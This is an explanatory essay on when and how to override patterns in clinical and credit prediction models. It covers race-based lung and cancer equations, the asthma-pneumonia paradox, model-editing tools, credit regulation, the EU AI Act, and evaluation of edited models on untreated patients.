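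Including race made spirometry equations better at describing lungs that researchers had classed as healthy. Predicting later illness is a better test, and race-specific values have shown little advantage there. When researchers compared them with race-neutral values introduced in 2022, AUC for outcomes such as breathlessness, new asthma and death differed by at most about 0.01. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found no advantage in modeling breathlessness or lung scans in two groups of smokers.

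### Who gains and loses from the lung equations

The new values are roughly a weighted average across racial groups, so a Black person's result now looks worse than before and a White person's looks better. The table shows the changes projected from a national survey if the whole United States switched to the new values. These projections come from a 2024 analysis that the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* explains to reporters.

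| Outcome | Change among Black people | Change among White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without obstructed airflow | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Ineligible for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Annual disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

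About 216,000 Black veterans would receive higher payments, while about 150,000 White veterans would lose either $1,991 or $4,110 a year. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates. The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job.

The same change can therefore help and harm the same person. A Black worker with a lower result may qualify for compensation but fail the medical examination for a new job. In another study, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend surgery for Black patients with lung cancer, which could spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

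AUC reflects very little of this because it averages performance over every possible threshold, while disability rules and job requirements use particular ones. For most outcomes, the new values correctly identified more Black participants who were or would become ill, but also produced more false positives among them. Among White participants, they identified fewer people who were or would become ill and produced fewer false positives.

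Hospitals are adopting the new values despite disagreement over their effects. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, and the University of California, San Francisco, have both switched to them. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, a study of actual test results, found that the new values raised the number of Black people classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%. Nobody yet knows how many of these new findings represent disease that the old values missed.

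### When leaving race out hides a risk

Cancer models provide the best evidence against removing race from every risk equation. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues built four models to predict whether cancer would return after surgery, using data on 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and made the models fairer by several measures. Simply omitting race could therefore lead doctors to give minority patients the wrong care.

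Critics can reply that race is only a proxy for other causes, such as unequal treatment, and that developers should record those instead. But recording them in future doesn't help a patient whose record lacks the information today. When a doctor decides how closely to monitor someone after surgery, the chance of recurrence matters whatever its cause. The objection would be stronger if doctors used the model to choose treatments, because the effects of past treatment could then mislead them, as with asthma.

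A model of advanced breast cancer shows a similar effect. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, predictions were best calibrated for every group when the model included race and ethnicity. Including them also led the model to flag a larger share of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, but a smaller share of the Asian and White women who did. Removing race would help Asian and White women get extra screening but make Black and Hispanic women less likely to get it.

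Including race in a model can also compensate for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer, which is less reliably recorded for Black patients. It compared a model that ignored race with one that included it and let the effect of family history differ for Black participants.

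An invented example shows why including race in a model can help. Suppose 20% of people in each group have a family history of a disease, which raises their own risk of it from 2% to 6%. The records capture every such history among White patients but only half of them among Black patients. A White patient with no recorded history then has a risk of 2%, while a Black patient with no recorded history has a risk of about 2.4%, because one in nine such patients does have a family history. A model that omits race will underestimate the Black patient's risk, because it can't give less weight to a blank entry when the patient is Black.

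Hospitals could collect better family histories. A direct measure of how complete each record is could also replace race in the equation, which would avoid raising the predicted risk of a Black patient whose history is fully known. Until they have such data, removing race leaves the original error in place and takes away a partial correction.

### Is more information always better?

The economist Charles Manski makes a general case for keeping race. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), he treats it as one more piece of information that may help predict illness. The underlying argument comes from decision theory. Let x be everything else a doctor knows about a patient, z the patient's race, and U(a) the benefit to the patient of action a. Then

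E[maxₐ E[U(a) | x, z] | x] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a) | x].

The left side is the average benefit when the doctor chooses the best action for each combination of x and z. The right side is the benefit when the doctor must choose one action for everyone with the same x. The left side can't be smaller, because a doctor who knows z can ignore it. This holds even if race doesn't cause the illness.

But the inequality holds only if we use the true expected benefit of each action. If past care differed between racial groups, using race as an input could make decisions worse, just as using asthma could. The argument also applies to only one patient at a time, so it doesn't show who should receive a scarce kidney.

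Some people object to using race even when it improves predictions. Manski knows of no research on how many Americans hold this view, and suggests that some of the objectors would accept using race if the health benefits were large enough.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots et al., 2023) estimated the effect of leaving race out of diabetes risk models. Models that use only age and body mass index make systematic errors between groups, as *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) also shows. They underestimate Asian patients' risk, so some don't get screening that would benefit them, and they lead some White patients to have unnecessary tests. Yet adding race was worth an average of only about $7.77 per Asian person and $1.60 per White person, and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic people.

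One reason is that the recommendation changes only for people near the screening threshold, which was a 1.5% risk. Mistakes there also cost little if the threshold is where the costs and benefits of screening balance. Suppose that finding a case is worth B. The net benefit of screening someone with risk p is then

B × (p − 0.015).

If someone's true risk is 1.7% but a race-blind model predicts 1.4%, that person loses an average of 0.2% of B by missing the test. Doctors who have other reasons to avoid using race may find that loss acceptable, but it falls only on the people whose recommendations change. If the model changed the recommendation for one Asian person in 20, an average loss of $7.77 per Asian person would be about $155 for each person affected.

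### Where removal helped and where it harmed

Thresholds also help to explain why a modest error in the kidney equation did so much damage. Patients start to earn waiting time for a transplant only when their estimated kidney function falls below 20, so someone just above that threshold may end up years behind someone just below it. Steps in disability payments work in a similar way. In race-free diabetes screening, people near the threshold gain little by qualifying, so even badly calibrated predictions may do most people little harm.

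It also matters whether the race term made people look healthier or sicker, and how the decision treats people who look sick. The kidney equation made Black patients look healthier, which delayed their access to transplants. In the breast cancer model, race helped identify Black women who needed more screening, so removing it would hide that need. With the lung equations, the effect depends on the decision, because a worse result leads to compensation in one and exclusion in another.

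The effect of removing race also depends on what is being predicted. Race improved predictions of cancer recurrence, which doctors need to plan follow-up. In the lung equations, it improved estimates of "normal" volume but not predictions of illness, so removing it took away less that was useful.

The evidence for benefits is still narrow. Khazanchi and colleagues measured transplants after hospitals had corrected old waiting times, but not the health of patients diagnosed with the new equation. Most of the lung figures are projections. The cancer and diabetes studies compare predictions or estimated benefits, so they don't show that patients were harmed when a clinic removed race from its equations.

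Better measurements can make the choice easier. Adding cystatin C to the race-free kidney equation nearly eliminated the typical error for Black participants, although the equation still overestimated GFR for others. More complete family histories might also help with cancer screening. Lung function is harder because researchers can measure a person's lungs precisely and still disagree about how large they would have been without past harm.

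## How can a departure from the data be justified?

An editor who overrides a true pattern can't defend the change with scores on the same kind of data, because those scores will normally get worse. The defence has to come from elsewhere, and it needs answers to five questions:

1. Why does the association exist?
2. Would acting on the prediction remove the cause of the association, or do more harm in some other way?
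3. In which direction should the prediction move, and how far?
4. Who is worse off after the change?
5. Would a cheaper remedy work as well?

Sending asthma patients home would take away the care that probably keeps their risk low, but forecasting their risk for an insurer would not. Acting on many other patterns that look unfair or strange would also leave their causes in place, so an editor needs a different argument for changing those patterns in the model.

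The direction of a correction is usually easier to defend than its size. Medical knowledge may justify setting the effect of asthma to zero, but making asthma raise the predicted risk requires separate evidence for the size of the increase.

### Do people with asthma die less often from pneumonia?

Studies of other hospital patients have found a similar pattern to the pneumonia project. The largest used a 20% sample of American hospital discharges in 2012 to compare 23,386 people with asthma and 203,603 without, all in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) reports that, after adjustment for other differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for people with asthma. For someone whose risk would otherwise be 10%, that means a risk of about 4.4%. The Cleveland Clinic explains that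 the researchers excluded current and former smokers to avoid confusing asthma with lung damage from smoking.

*Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,520 patients with pandemic flu in 75 British hospitals. Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. Results for COVID-19 are weaker. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled Spanish studies and found 22% lower odds of death for patients with asthma. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies from several continents and found 13% lower odds, a difference that could be due to chance.

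The usual explanation, that asthma patients get faster and better care, has some support. Infection Control Today reports that asthma patients in the British study reached hospital earlier in their illness. Those who did well had been using inhaled steroids regularly and received more steroids on admission. Age, other illnesses, antiviral drugs and antibiotics did not account for the difference. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* reports that, among American patients with the same flu, 61% of those with asthma received steroids by mouth or vein, compared with 29% of those without it.

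But steroids complicate the case for an edit. A patient sent home misses the steroids given on admission but still has an inhaler. If regular inhaler use explains much of the low death rate, some of the protection would continue at home, and the untreated risk would be lower than the usual explanation implies.

Asthma itself might also protect people. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* reports that an asthma-like condition protected mice from a deadly combination of flu and bacterial infection. It also notes that in the British study, earlier steroid use was associated with better outcomes only in patients who had asthma, so steroids may not be protective by themselves.

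The American discharge data are another reason to doubt that quick treatment of breathing problems fully explains the lower risks among people with asthma. Their risks were also lower within each type of infection, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Paying close attention to their breathing would not obviously get them faster treatment for a urinary infection, although they may see doctors more often in general.

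Hospitals may also admit asthma patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, which would make asthma look protective among inpatients. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* studied 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic lung diseases. Those who used inhaled steroids were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital, but their death rate was not significantly different. Only ten patients died, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Milder illness probably doesn't explain the British result, because asthma patients there were more likely than others to arrive with severe breathing trouble.

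A single input for asthma may also be too crude. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied patients with severe sepsis and separated those with stable asthma from those having an attack. Stable asthma was associated with a 35% lower death rate over 28 days. Patients having an attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care as patients without asthma, though the confidence interval ran from 1.35 to 12. Recording whether a patient is having an attack might therefore be a better fix than removing the asthma effect for everyone.

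Evidence in the other direction is limited. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* found a 56% higher death rate among people with both asthma and pneumonia, but compared them with a general control group, so the pneumonia may explain much of the increase. *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) found no significant difference in severity between patients with and without asthma, but only 11 of the patients had asthma. The same researchers had earlier found that people with asthma are more likely to get this disease, which includes some severe pneumonias. That higher risk of infection may be part of what doctors mean when they call asthma dangerous, but it doesn't show that asthma makes patients more likely to die once infected.

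None of these studies compares similar asthma patients treated in hospital and at home, so they don't show that a model would be right to send such patients home. They do weaken the claim that hospital care explains the whole pattern. On this evidence, deleting the asthma effect is easier to defend than replacing it with a large increase in risk, because deletion requires only the claim that a low death rate among hospital patients is a poor reason to send someone home.

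### Patients over 100

The edit for patients over 100 needs a different defence, because nobody has shown that treatment explains their low predicted risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop could be due to outliers in a small sample, or to "good genes" that help these patients recover.

Their sample contained only 28 patients that old. If each had a 20% risk of death, two to ten deaths would be unsurprising, so the recorded death rate could easily fall anywhere from 7% to 36%. If the drop is noise, levelling the curve isn't a departure. If it reflects good genes, a patient sent home still has those genes, and the low prediction may remain correct. In either case, the editor can't use the argument that works for asthma.

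The physicians argued that the model should not deny these patients care until someone shows that they are safer. This is a reasonable temporary rule, and it supports raising the curve to the level of slightly younger patients but no further. Records from other hospitals could show whether the drop is real. In the meantime, a hospital could leave the model unchanged and have a doctor review every patient over 100, which would affect about one patient in 180.

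### Low blood pressure and the harm of missing a case

The physician raised the predicted sepsis risk of children with very low blood pressure partly because missing a case does more harm than a false alarm. A decision threshold can already account for that difference.

Let p be a child's probability of sepsis, M the harm of not treating a child who has it, and F the harm of treating a child who doesn't. The expected harm of waiting is pM, and the expected harm of treating is (1 − p)F. Treating is better when

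p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a hospital treats children whose predicted risk of sepsis is above 5%, because it judges missing a case to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If an editor then doubles the odds of sepsis for some children because missed cases are worse, the same harm is counted twice. The hospital will treat those children whenever their original predicted risk is above 2.6%, as if missing a case were 38 times as bad. The edited number is also no longer a probability that another hospital could use if it weighs the two errors differently.

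The editor can reply that the threshold applies to every child, while this problem affects very few. Lowering it enough to catch these children would also cause false alarms among children whose risk the model had estimated well. A medical argument also supported the edit, since a real fall in blood pressure is a warning sign of severe sepsis. Most of the very low readings were probably errors, which would make the few truly ill children look safer to the model than they were.

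This is a good argument for treating those readings differently, but not necessarily for changing the probability. Suppose 80% of very low readings are errors in children with a 2% risk of sepsis, and the other 20% are real readings in children with a 30% risk. The average risk is 7.6%, which is the correct prediction for a child when the reading is all anyone knows. Measuring blood pressure again will separate the two groups of children, which raising the prediction can't do. If the software can't request a second measurement, or if waiting for one would be dangerous, changing the probability may be the best choice. Whoever changes it should then state that the new number includes a judgment about harm.

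### A lower threshold for one group

In the invented hospital, asthma patients have a predicted risk of 5%, and the hospital admits anyone above 8%. Lowering the threshold to 4% would get them admitted, but in a real hospital it would also fill beds with other patients with predicted risks between 4% and 8%.

A lower threshold for asthma patients alone avoids this, and it can produce exactly the same decisions as editing the model. Suppose the edit adds 1.56 to an asthma patient's log-odds, which turns a 5% risk into 20%. Admitting anyone above 8% after this edit has the same effect as leaving the predictions alone and admitting asthma patients above 1.8% and everyone else above 8%.

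The better choice depends on how people will understand the number. If a doctor will read it as the patient's risk at home, the prediction should change, because 5% is wrong for that purpose. If the screen describes it as the death rate among similar patients in the past, 5% is correct, and the hospital should change the admission rule instead. Changing the rule also keeps the estimate separate from the decision to override it, so a reviewer can examine each one.

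### Predicting something else

Changing the outcome a model predicts can sometimes remove a harmful pattern without overriding any data. Obermeyer and colleagues could predict chronic conditions instead of medical costs because their hospital had recorded both. Similarly, a pneumonia model could count intensive care as a bad outcome alongside death, as Cooper and colleagues partly did with their "dire outcomes". A patient who survived because of intensive care would then no longer count as low risk.

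Predicting intensive care or death, instead of death alone, has limits. In the invented hospital, every asthma patient received intensive care, so the new model would predict a 100% risk for all of them. It would be predicting what doctors do, including any unnecessary treatment they give. The pattern can also remain after the change. Myles and colleagues already used this combined outcome, and asthma patients still did better.

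A more direct remedy is to train the model to predict the untreated risk, which van Geloven and colleagues recommended in 2020 for decisions about starting a treatment. Estimating it from ordinary records usually requires three assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded details, those whom doctors treated and those whom they didn't would have had the same risk without treatment.
- Patients of every kind had some chance of going without treatment.
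- Going without treatment means the same thing in the records as it will when people use the model.

Let L be the recorded information, beyond the model's inputs X, that influenced the doctors' choices. As before, T = 0 means that a patient stayed at home. If the assumptions hold,

E[Y⁰ | X] = Σ P(L = l | X) × E[Y | X, L = l, T = 0],

where the sum covers every possible value l. In words, the analyst finds the death rate at home for each kind of patient and then averages those rates according to how common each kind is among all patients, including the ones in hospital.

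Suppose 100 asthma patients arrive at a clinic, half with mild symptoms and half with severe ones. Doctors send home 40 of the mild patients, of whom two die, and ten of the severe patients, of whom three die. The death rate among those sent home is five in 50, or 10%, but only a fifth of them had severe symptoms, compared with half of all the patients. Weighting the mild and severe death rates by their shares of all patients gives an untreated risk of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. If nobody had recorded severity, the analyst would have had only the 10% figure.

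The 30% estimate is also imprecise. It comes from only ten people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If doctors had admitted every severe patient, the method would have produced no estimate for them at all. It can't produce one for any of the 14,199 pneumonia inpatients, since none of them stayed at home. The smaller dataset from 2005 did include people treated at home, so researchers could try the method there, although very few of its 2,287 patients are likely to have had asthma and stayed at home. Even a rough estimate would be a better basis than a guess for choosing the size of an edit.

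### Choosing among nearly equal models

The Rashomon set consists of all models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best model's loss. If it contains a model without the harmful pattern, a developer can choose that model and give up little accuracy.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to map this set for additive models. Let w be the list of all the numbers in a model's tables and w* the list that fits best. Near w*, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance, so the set of models within a margin ε is approximately

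½(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ ε,

where H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. This is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. It is long in directions where changing the model hardly affects the fit, and a developer can search it for a model that obeys some rule, such as a curve that only rises.

In the invented hospital, the best possible log loss was 0.189. A margin of 1% allows a model to predict a risk of up to about 10% for asthma patients if its other predictions stay the same. A prediction of 10% would keep them in hospital, since the threshold is 8%. Predicting their full untreated risk of 20% would raise the loss by about 5%, which is outside the margin.

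Data can be strong evidence against a model that is only slightly less accurate. Predicting 10% reduces overall accuracy only slightly, mainly because asthma patients are only a tenth of the total. With 1,000 patients, chance could plausibly explain the difference in fit between predictions of 5% and 10%. With 14,000 patients in the same proportions, it almost certainly could not, although the average loss per patient would be the same. Choosing the model that predicts 10% would then be a departure from the data and would need a reason, even though the loss of accuracy is small.

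### Can editors write in whatever they like?

One of the seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer raised the strongest practical objection to editing, telling Wang and colleagues that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The seven also disagreed about a real curve.

The model used Lending Club records to predict whether an applicant would repay a loan, and one of its inputs was debt as a share of income. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8%, and then fell between 8% and 40%. Applicants with almost no debt therefore scored worse than those with a little. As one of the exercises, the researchers suggested raising the score for low debt.

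Five participants thought the pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. They still disagreed about what to do:

| Participant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Kept the rise, but smoothed small bumps | The bumps were probably overfitting |
| P3 | Raised low-debt scores to the level stretch | The curve should go one way, and other inputs measure experience with credit |
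| P4 | Was uncomfortable with raising the scores | Would want to ask finance experts first |
| P7 | Raised low-debt scores to the level stretch | A model should not punish people for having no debt |

This study is too small to show how often data scientists disagree, and the suggested exercise may have encouraged some of them to edit. But they gave different kinds of reasons, and some can be tested. If P1 is right, the bumps won't appear in new loans. P3's reason is weaker than it sounds, because if the model already includes the number of open accounts, training has taken that into account, and the remaining dip is what the other inputs could not explain. P7's reason is a value judgment, so loan records can't refute it.

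None of these reasons resembles the argument in the asthma case. Lending to someone with no debt doesn't remove the cause of their higher risk of default. The lender can still decide to ignore that risk, but it should describe the change as a policy and estimate how many more loans will go unpaid.

Banning hand edits wouldn't prevent such choices. Several participants already changed their models in other ways. One ran a program that smoothed every curve automatically, and P2 trained models with different settings and picked one that was accurate and showed the expected trends. Choosing a model by its graphs involves the same kind of judgment as editing by hand and can leave less of a record, though P2 considered retraining more "objective".

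GAM Changer saves every edit with a time, an identifier and a message, and the user has to review all the edits before saving the model. The program drafts each message by describing the change, and the user can add the reason. If the user doesn't, the history records what changed but not why. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features can't stop a determined or careless user from adding a harmful bias, and they call for guidelines written with experts and the people affected by edited models.

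A useful safeguard would be to have experts write down which way a curve should go before they see it, so that they can't invent the expectation to fit the graph. The physicians who worked with Hegselmann and colleagues noticed themselves inventing explanations for graphs already in front of them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American law requires a lender to give truthful reasons for refusing someone credit, but it does not generally require the lender to explain an edit to its model. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a main reason. This applies even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan; the commentary's example is the age of a car. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a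 factor counted against the applicant.

The rule therefore allows strange patterns but requires lenders to disclose them. Two participants in the GAM Changer study said that this duty forced them to remove counterintuitive patterns, since applicants call and ask for explanations. Changing the model is a legitimate response if the new scores determine the decision, but changing only the explanation would break the rule. Moving the judgment outside the model doesn't avoid disclosure either, because a lender that automatically refuses someone over a single factor, such as a past bankruptcy, must name that factor.

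In one case, the law requires a departure from the data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a statistically sound credit score may use an applicant's age but may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The ban applies even if older applicants in the lender's records defaulted more often. The CFPB says a lender that builds separate scoring models for different age groups must also make sure they don't penalize elderly applicants as a class.

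Another legal reason to change a credit model has become weaker. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that, without good reason, harmed one group more than another. This gave lenders a reason to look for an equally accurate model that refused fewer people in a disadvantaged group. Lenders can still look for such models, but the CFPB removed the theory from its main lending regulation effective July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

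### Guidance for banks

On April 17, 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. They also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit scores, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. Supervisors can't enforce it and won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

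Several of the guidance's recommendations fit edited models well. It says that banks should document important assumptions and qualitative judgments, and that models should be challenged by independent experts with enough standing to get them changed. It also recognizes that a sound model with accurate outputs can be very risky if misused. Using a hospital death model to decide who stays at home fits that description.

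Where a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the Federal Reserve advises comparing its predictions with real outcomes to see how good that judgment was. This works for an edit meant to improve predictions of future defaults, but it can mislead when an edit corrects for the effect of a treatment. If patients keep receiving the treatment, the edited predictions will look wrong even when they are right about the untreated risk. Large errors are also a common reason to recalibrate or rebuild a model, and training on new records could bring back the pattern the edit removed. The staff who monitor a model therefore need to know which of its departures from the data are deliberate.

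### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. The Act doesn't require the highest possible accuracy, so it allows a justified departure from the data. But a provider that edits a model after testing it would need to test it again, because the old accuracy figure may no longer be correct.

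The Act also requires that people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. A doctor using an edited pneumonia model can't do this properly without knowing whether its number is the risk under past care or the risk at home.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for one list of uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to credit assessment and the later one to medical devices.

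High-risk systems on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. That wording doesn't make clear whether editing a single curve counts as a significant change. If it does, a company could avoid the new duties by leaving a harmful pattern in an old model.

The same regulation may make it easier to find out which people an edit harms. It lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

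### What a record of an edit should contain

No law or guidance described here specifies how to record an edit. A useful record would let someone who disagrees with the edit check the reasons for it, undo it, or find evidence against it. The table shows what a record of deleting the asthma effect might contain.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision the model informs | Which pneumonia patients can stay at home; not suitable for insurance forecasts |
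| Meaning of the prediction | An estimate of the risk of death without hospital care |
| Exact change | Both asthma entries set to zero; old values and model version saved |
| People responsible | The editor, the clinician who advised and an independent reviewer |
| Evidence that the pattern is real | Odds of death 20% lower with asthma; several kinds of model agree |
| Suspected cause | Faster and more intensive care; inhaled steroids or asthma itself may also contribute |
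| Reason for the size of the change | No good estimate of the risk at home, so no increase above zero |
| Value judgments | Unnecessary admission preferred to a preventable death at home |
| Alternatives considered | Doctor's review of all asthma patients; separate threshold; data on patients treated at home |
| People affected | More asthma patients admitted, with some risk of hospital infection; fewer beds for others |
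| Cost on old records | Change in log loss, calibration and admissions, for asthma patients and for everyone |
| Instructions for retraining | Check whether asthma or a proxy lowers the risk again |
| Evidence that would reverse the edit | Lower death rates at home for patients with asthma than for comparable patients without it |

The last entry needs care. Similar death rates at home for patients with and without asthma would support leaving asthma's effect on the predicted risk at zero, while a higher rate among patients with asthma would support making asthma raise the predicted risk.

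## How can anyone tell whether decisions improved?

A hospital that has edited its pneumonia model will want to know whether patients are better off. It can't tell from the usual test score, which tends to fall whether the edit was good or bad. Other checks range from the easiest, which need only the model's predictions and show what the edit changed, to the hardest, which need new patients but can show whether the change helped.

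### Did the edit change only what it should?

The simplest check is to run the old and new models on the same patients and compare the predictions. In an additive model, the differences should match the edit exactly. Deleting the asthma term from the earlier example should raise the log-odds by 0.201 for every patient with asthma and lower them by 0.022 for everyone else. Any other difference means something else in the model changed too.

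Retraining can shift every prediction, so the developer has to count how many decisions change in each group. In the invented records, most asthma patients use inhalers. Suppose the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. Using the original model, it sends home all 100 asthma patients. If the developer drops the asthma column and retrains, the hospital still sends home 80 of them, along with 20 inhaler users without asthma whom it would have admitted under the original model. If the developer instead deletes the asthma term after training, the hospital admits all 100 asthma patients and still admits everyone it would have admitted under the original model. The developer can tell from these counts that retraining failed to fix the problem, without using any patient outcomes.

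GAM Changer, Wang and colleagues' editing program, helps users see who else an edit affects. For each input other than the edited one, it compares the affected patients with the whole training set, then lists the inputs with the largest differences first. To measure the difference, it squares the gap between the two groups' shares in each category, adds the squares and takes the square root. If women are half of all patients but three-quarters of those affected, the distance for sex is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. A small group can differ from the rest by chance, so a large distance is only a reason to examine that input more closely.

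### Proving that a one-way rule holds

Developers who use a penalty to make a neural network follow a one-way rule also need to check that the finished network obeys it. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) points out that such penalties can't guarantee this.

Graphs may not reveal a violation. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on data about criminal defendants, with a penalty on four of the 13 inputs. For one defendant, the graph for each of the four inputs looked right, but changing several inputs together broke the rule. For example, suppose a model gives a 30% risk of reoffending to someone with one earlier conviction and one missed court date. Removing either lowers the risk to 25%, as it should, but removing both raises it to 35%.

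Liu and colleagues' method covers networks whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. In such a network, the slope of the prediction depends only on which units are active. A tiny example with one input is

f(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 3 × max(0, x − 5).

Between 0 and 5, only the first unit is active and the slope is 2. Above 5, both units are active and the slope is 2 − 3 = −1. An optimization program searches for the lowest slope in the permitted range of inputs. It would certify that the network's output never falls as the input rises from 0 to 4, but not from 0 to 10.

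Finding the slope's exact minimum becomes impractical with around 1,000 units. But the program can stop early and give a value that the slope can't go below, and the network passes if that value is zero or more. Liu and colleagues check deeper networks two layers at a time. If a network fails, they strengthen the penalty and retrain it until it passes.

Another approach is to design a network that can't break the rule. Designers usually do this by banning negative weights, but *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that this can limit what the network can learn. The paper's design takes the lowest output of several such networks, each fed a specially constructed combination of the inputs, and can approximate any monotone function.

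A certificate proves that the model follows the rule, but not that the rule makes anyone safer. For example, a proxy such as inhaler use can still lower asthma patients' predicted risk.

### Scoring a model on patients who went untreated

The hospital also needs to know how well the edited model predicts the risk patients would face without treatment. Data from past patients who were not treated can help, but those patients were usually less ill than the rest.

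Weighting can correct for this. Among the 100 asthma patients at the invented clinic from the previous section, each patient sent home also represents similar patients whom doctors admitted, so that patient's weight is one divided by the share of similar patients sent home.

| Symptoms | Patients | Sent home | Died at home | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
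| Mild | 50 | 40 | 2 | 1.25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Severe | 50 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 50 | 15 |

The weighted group has the same mix of symptoms as all 100 patients, and its death rate is 17.5%, the same untreated risk as before. Suppose one of the 50 admitted patients also died, so the clinic recorded six deaths. For everyone, the unedited model predicts the historical risk of 6%, and the edited model predicts 15%. The next table gives each model's Brier score, or average squared error (lower is better).

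| Patients used for scoring | Death rate | Unedited model (6%) | Edited model (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, as recorded | 6% | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| The 50 sent home, unweighted | 10% | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| The 50 sent home, weighted | 17.5% | 0.158 | 0.145 |

Only the weighted score favors the edited model, and that score depends heavily on the three severely ill patients who died at home, each of whom counts five times. If just one of them had died, the weighted death rate would have been 7.5%, and the unedited model would have scored better.

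Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give the general formula. In the notation used earlier, where X is the model's inputs and L is other recorded information that influenced treatment, the score is the average over all patients of

(1 if T = 0, otherwise 0) / P(T = 0 | X, L) × (Y − prediction)².

This method requires the three assumptions described earlier for estimating untreated risk, and a good estimate of each patient's chance of going untreated. It works even if the prediction model is wrong, so it can score a hand-edited model as fairly as any other.

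If doctors relied on information that nobody recorded, the weights will be wrong. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information makes evaluations misleading. Without further assumptions, analysts may be able to calculate only a range for the result, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* does for some measures.

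### Does the weighted score pick a different model?

Boyer and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They fitted an ordinary model to everybody's recorded outcomes and a weighted model to predict outcomes without treatment. The ordinary model had the lower average squared error on recorded outcomes (2.9 compared with 5.5) but the higher error on outcomes without treatment (3.6 compared with 1.0). The weighted score recovered both models' errors on outcomes without treatment, while the usual score would have led a developer to choose the wrong model.

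They then used real data from an American heart study to predict the risk of heart attack and stroke over ten years if nobody took statins. Of 4,149 eligible people, 288 had a heart attack or stroke. The two models used the same inputs, including age, smoking and blood pressure, and they scored each model on people whose data had not been used to train it.

| Scoring method | Squared error, ordinary model | Squared error, untreated-risk model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, untreated-risk model |
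|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Modeling outcomes without statins | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Both combined | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

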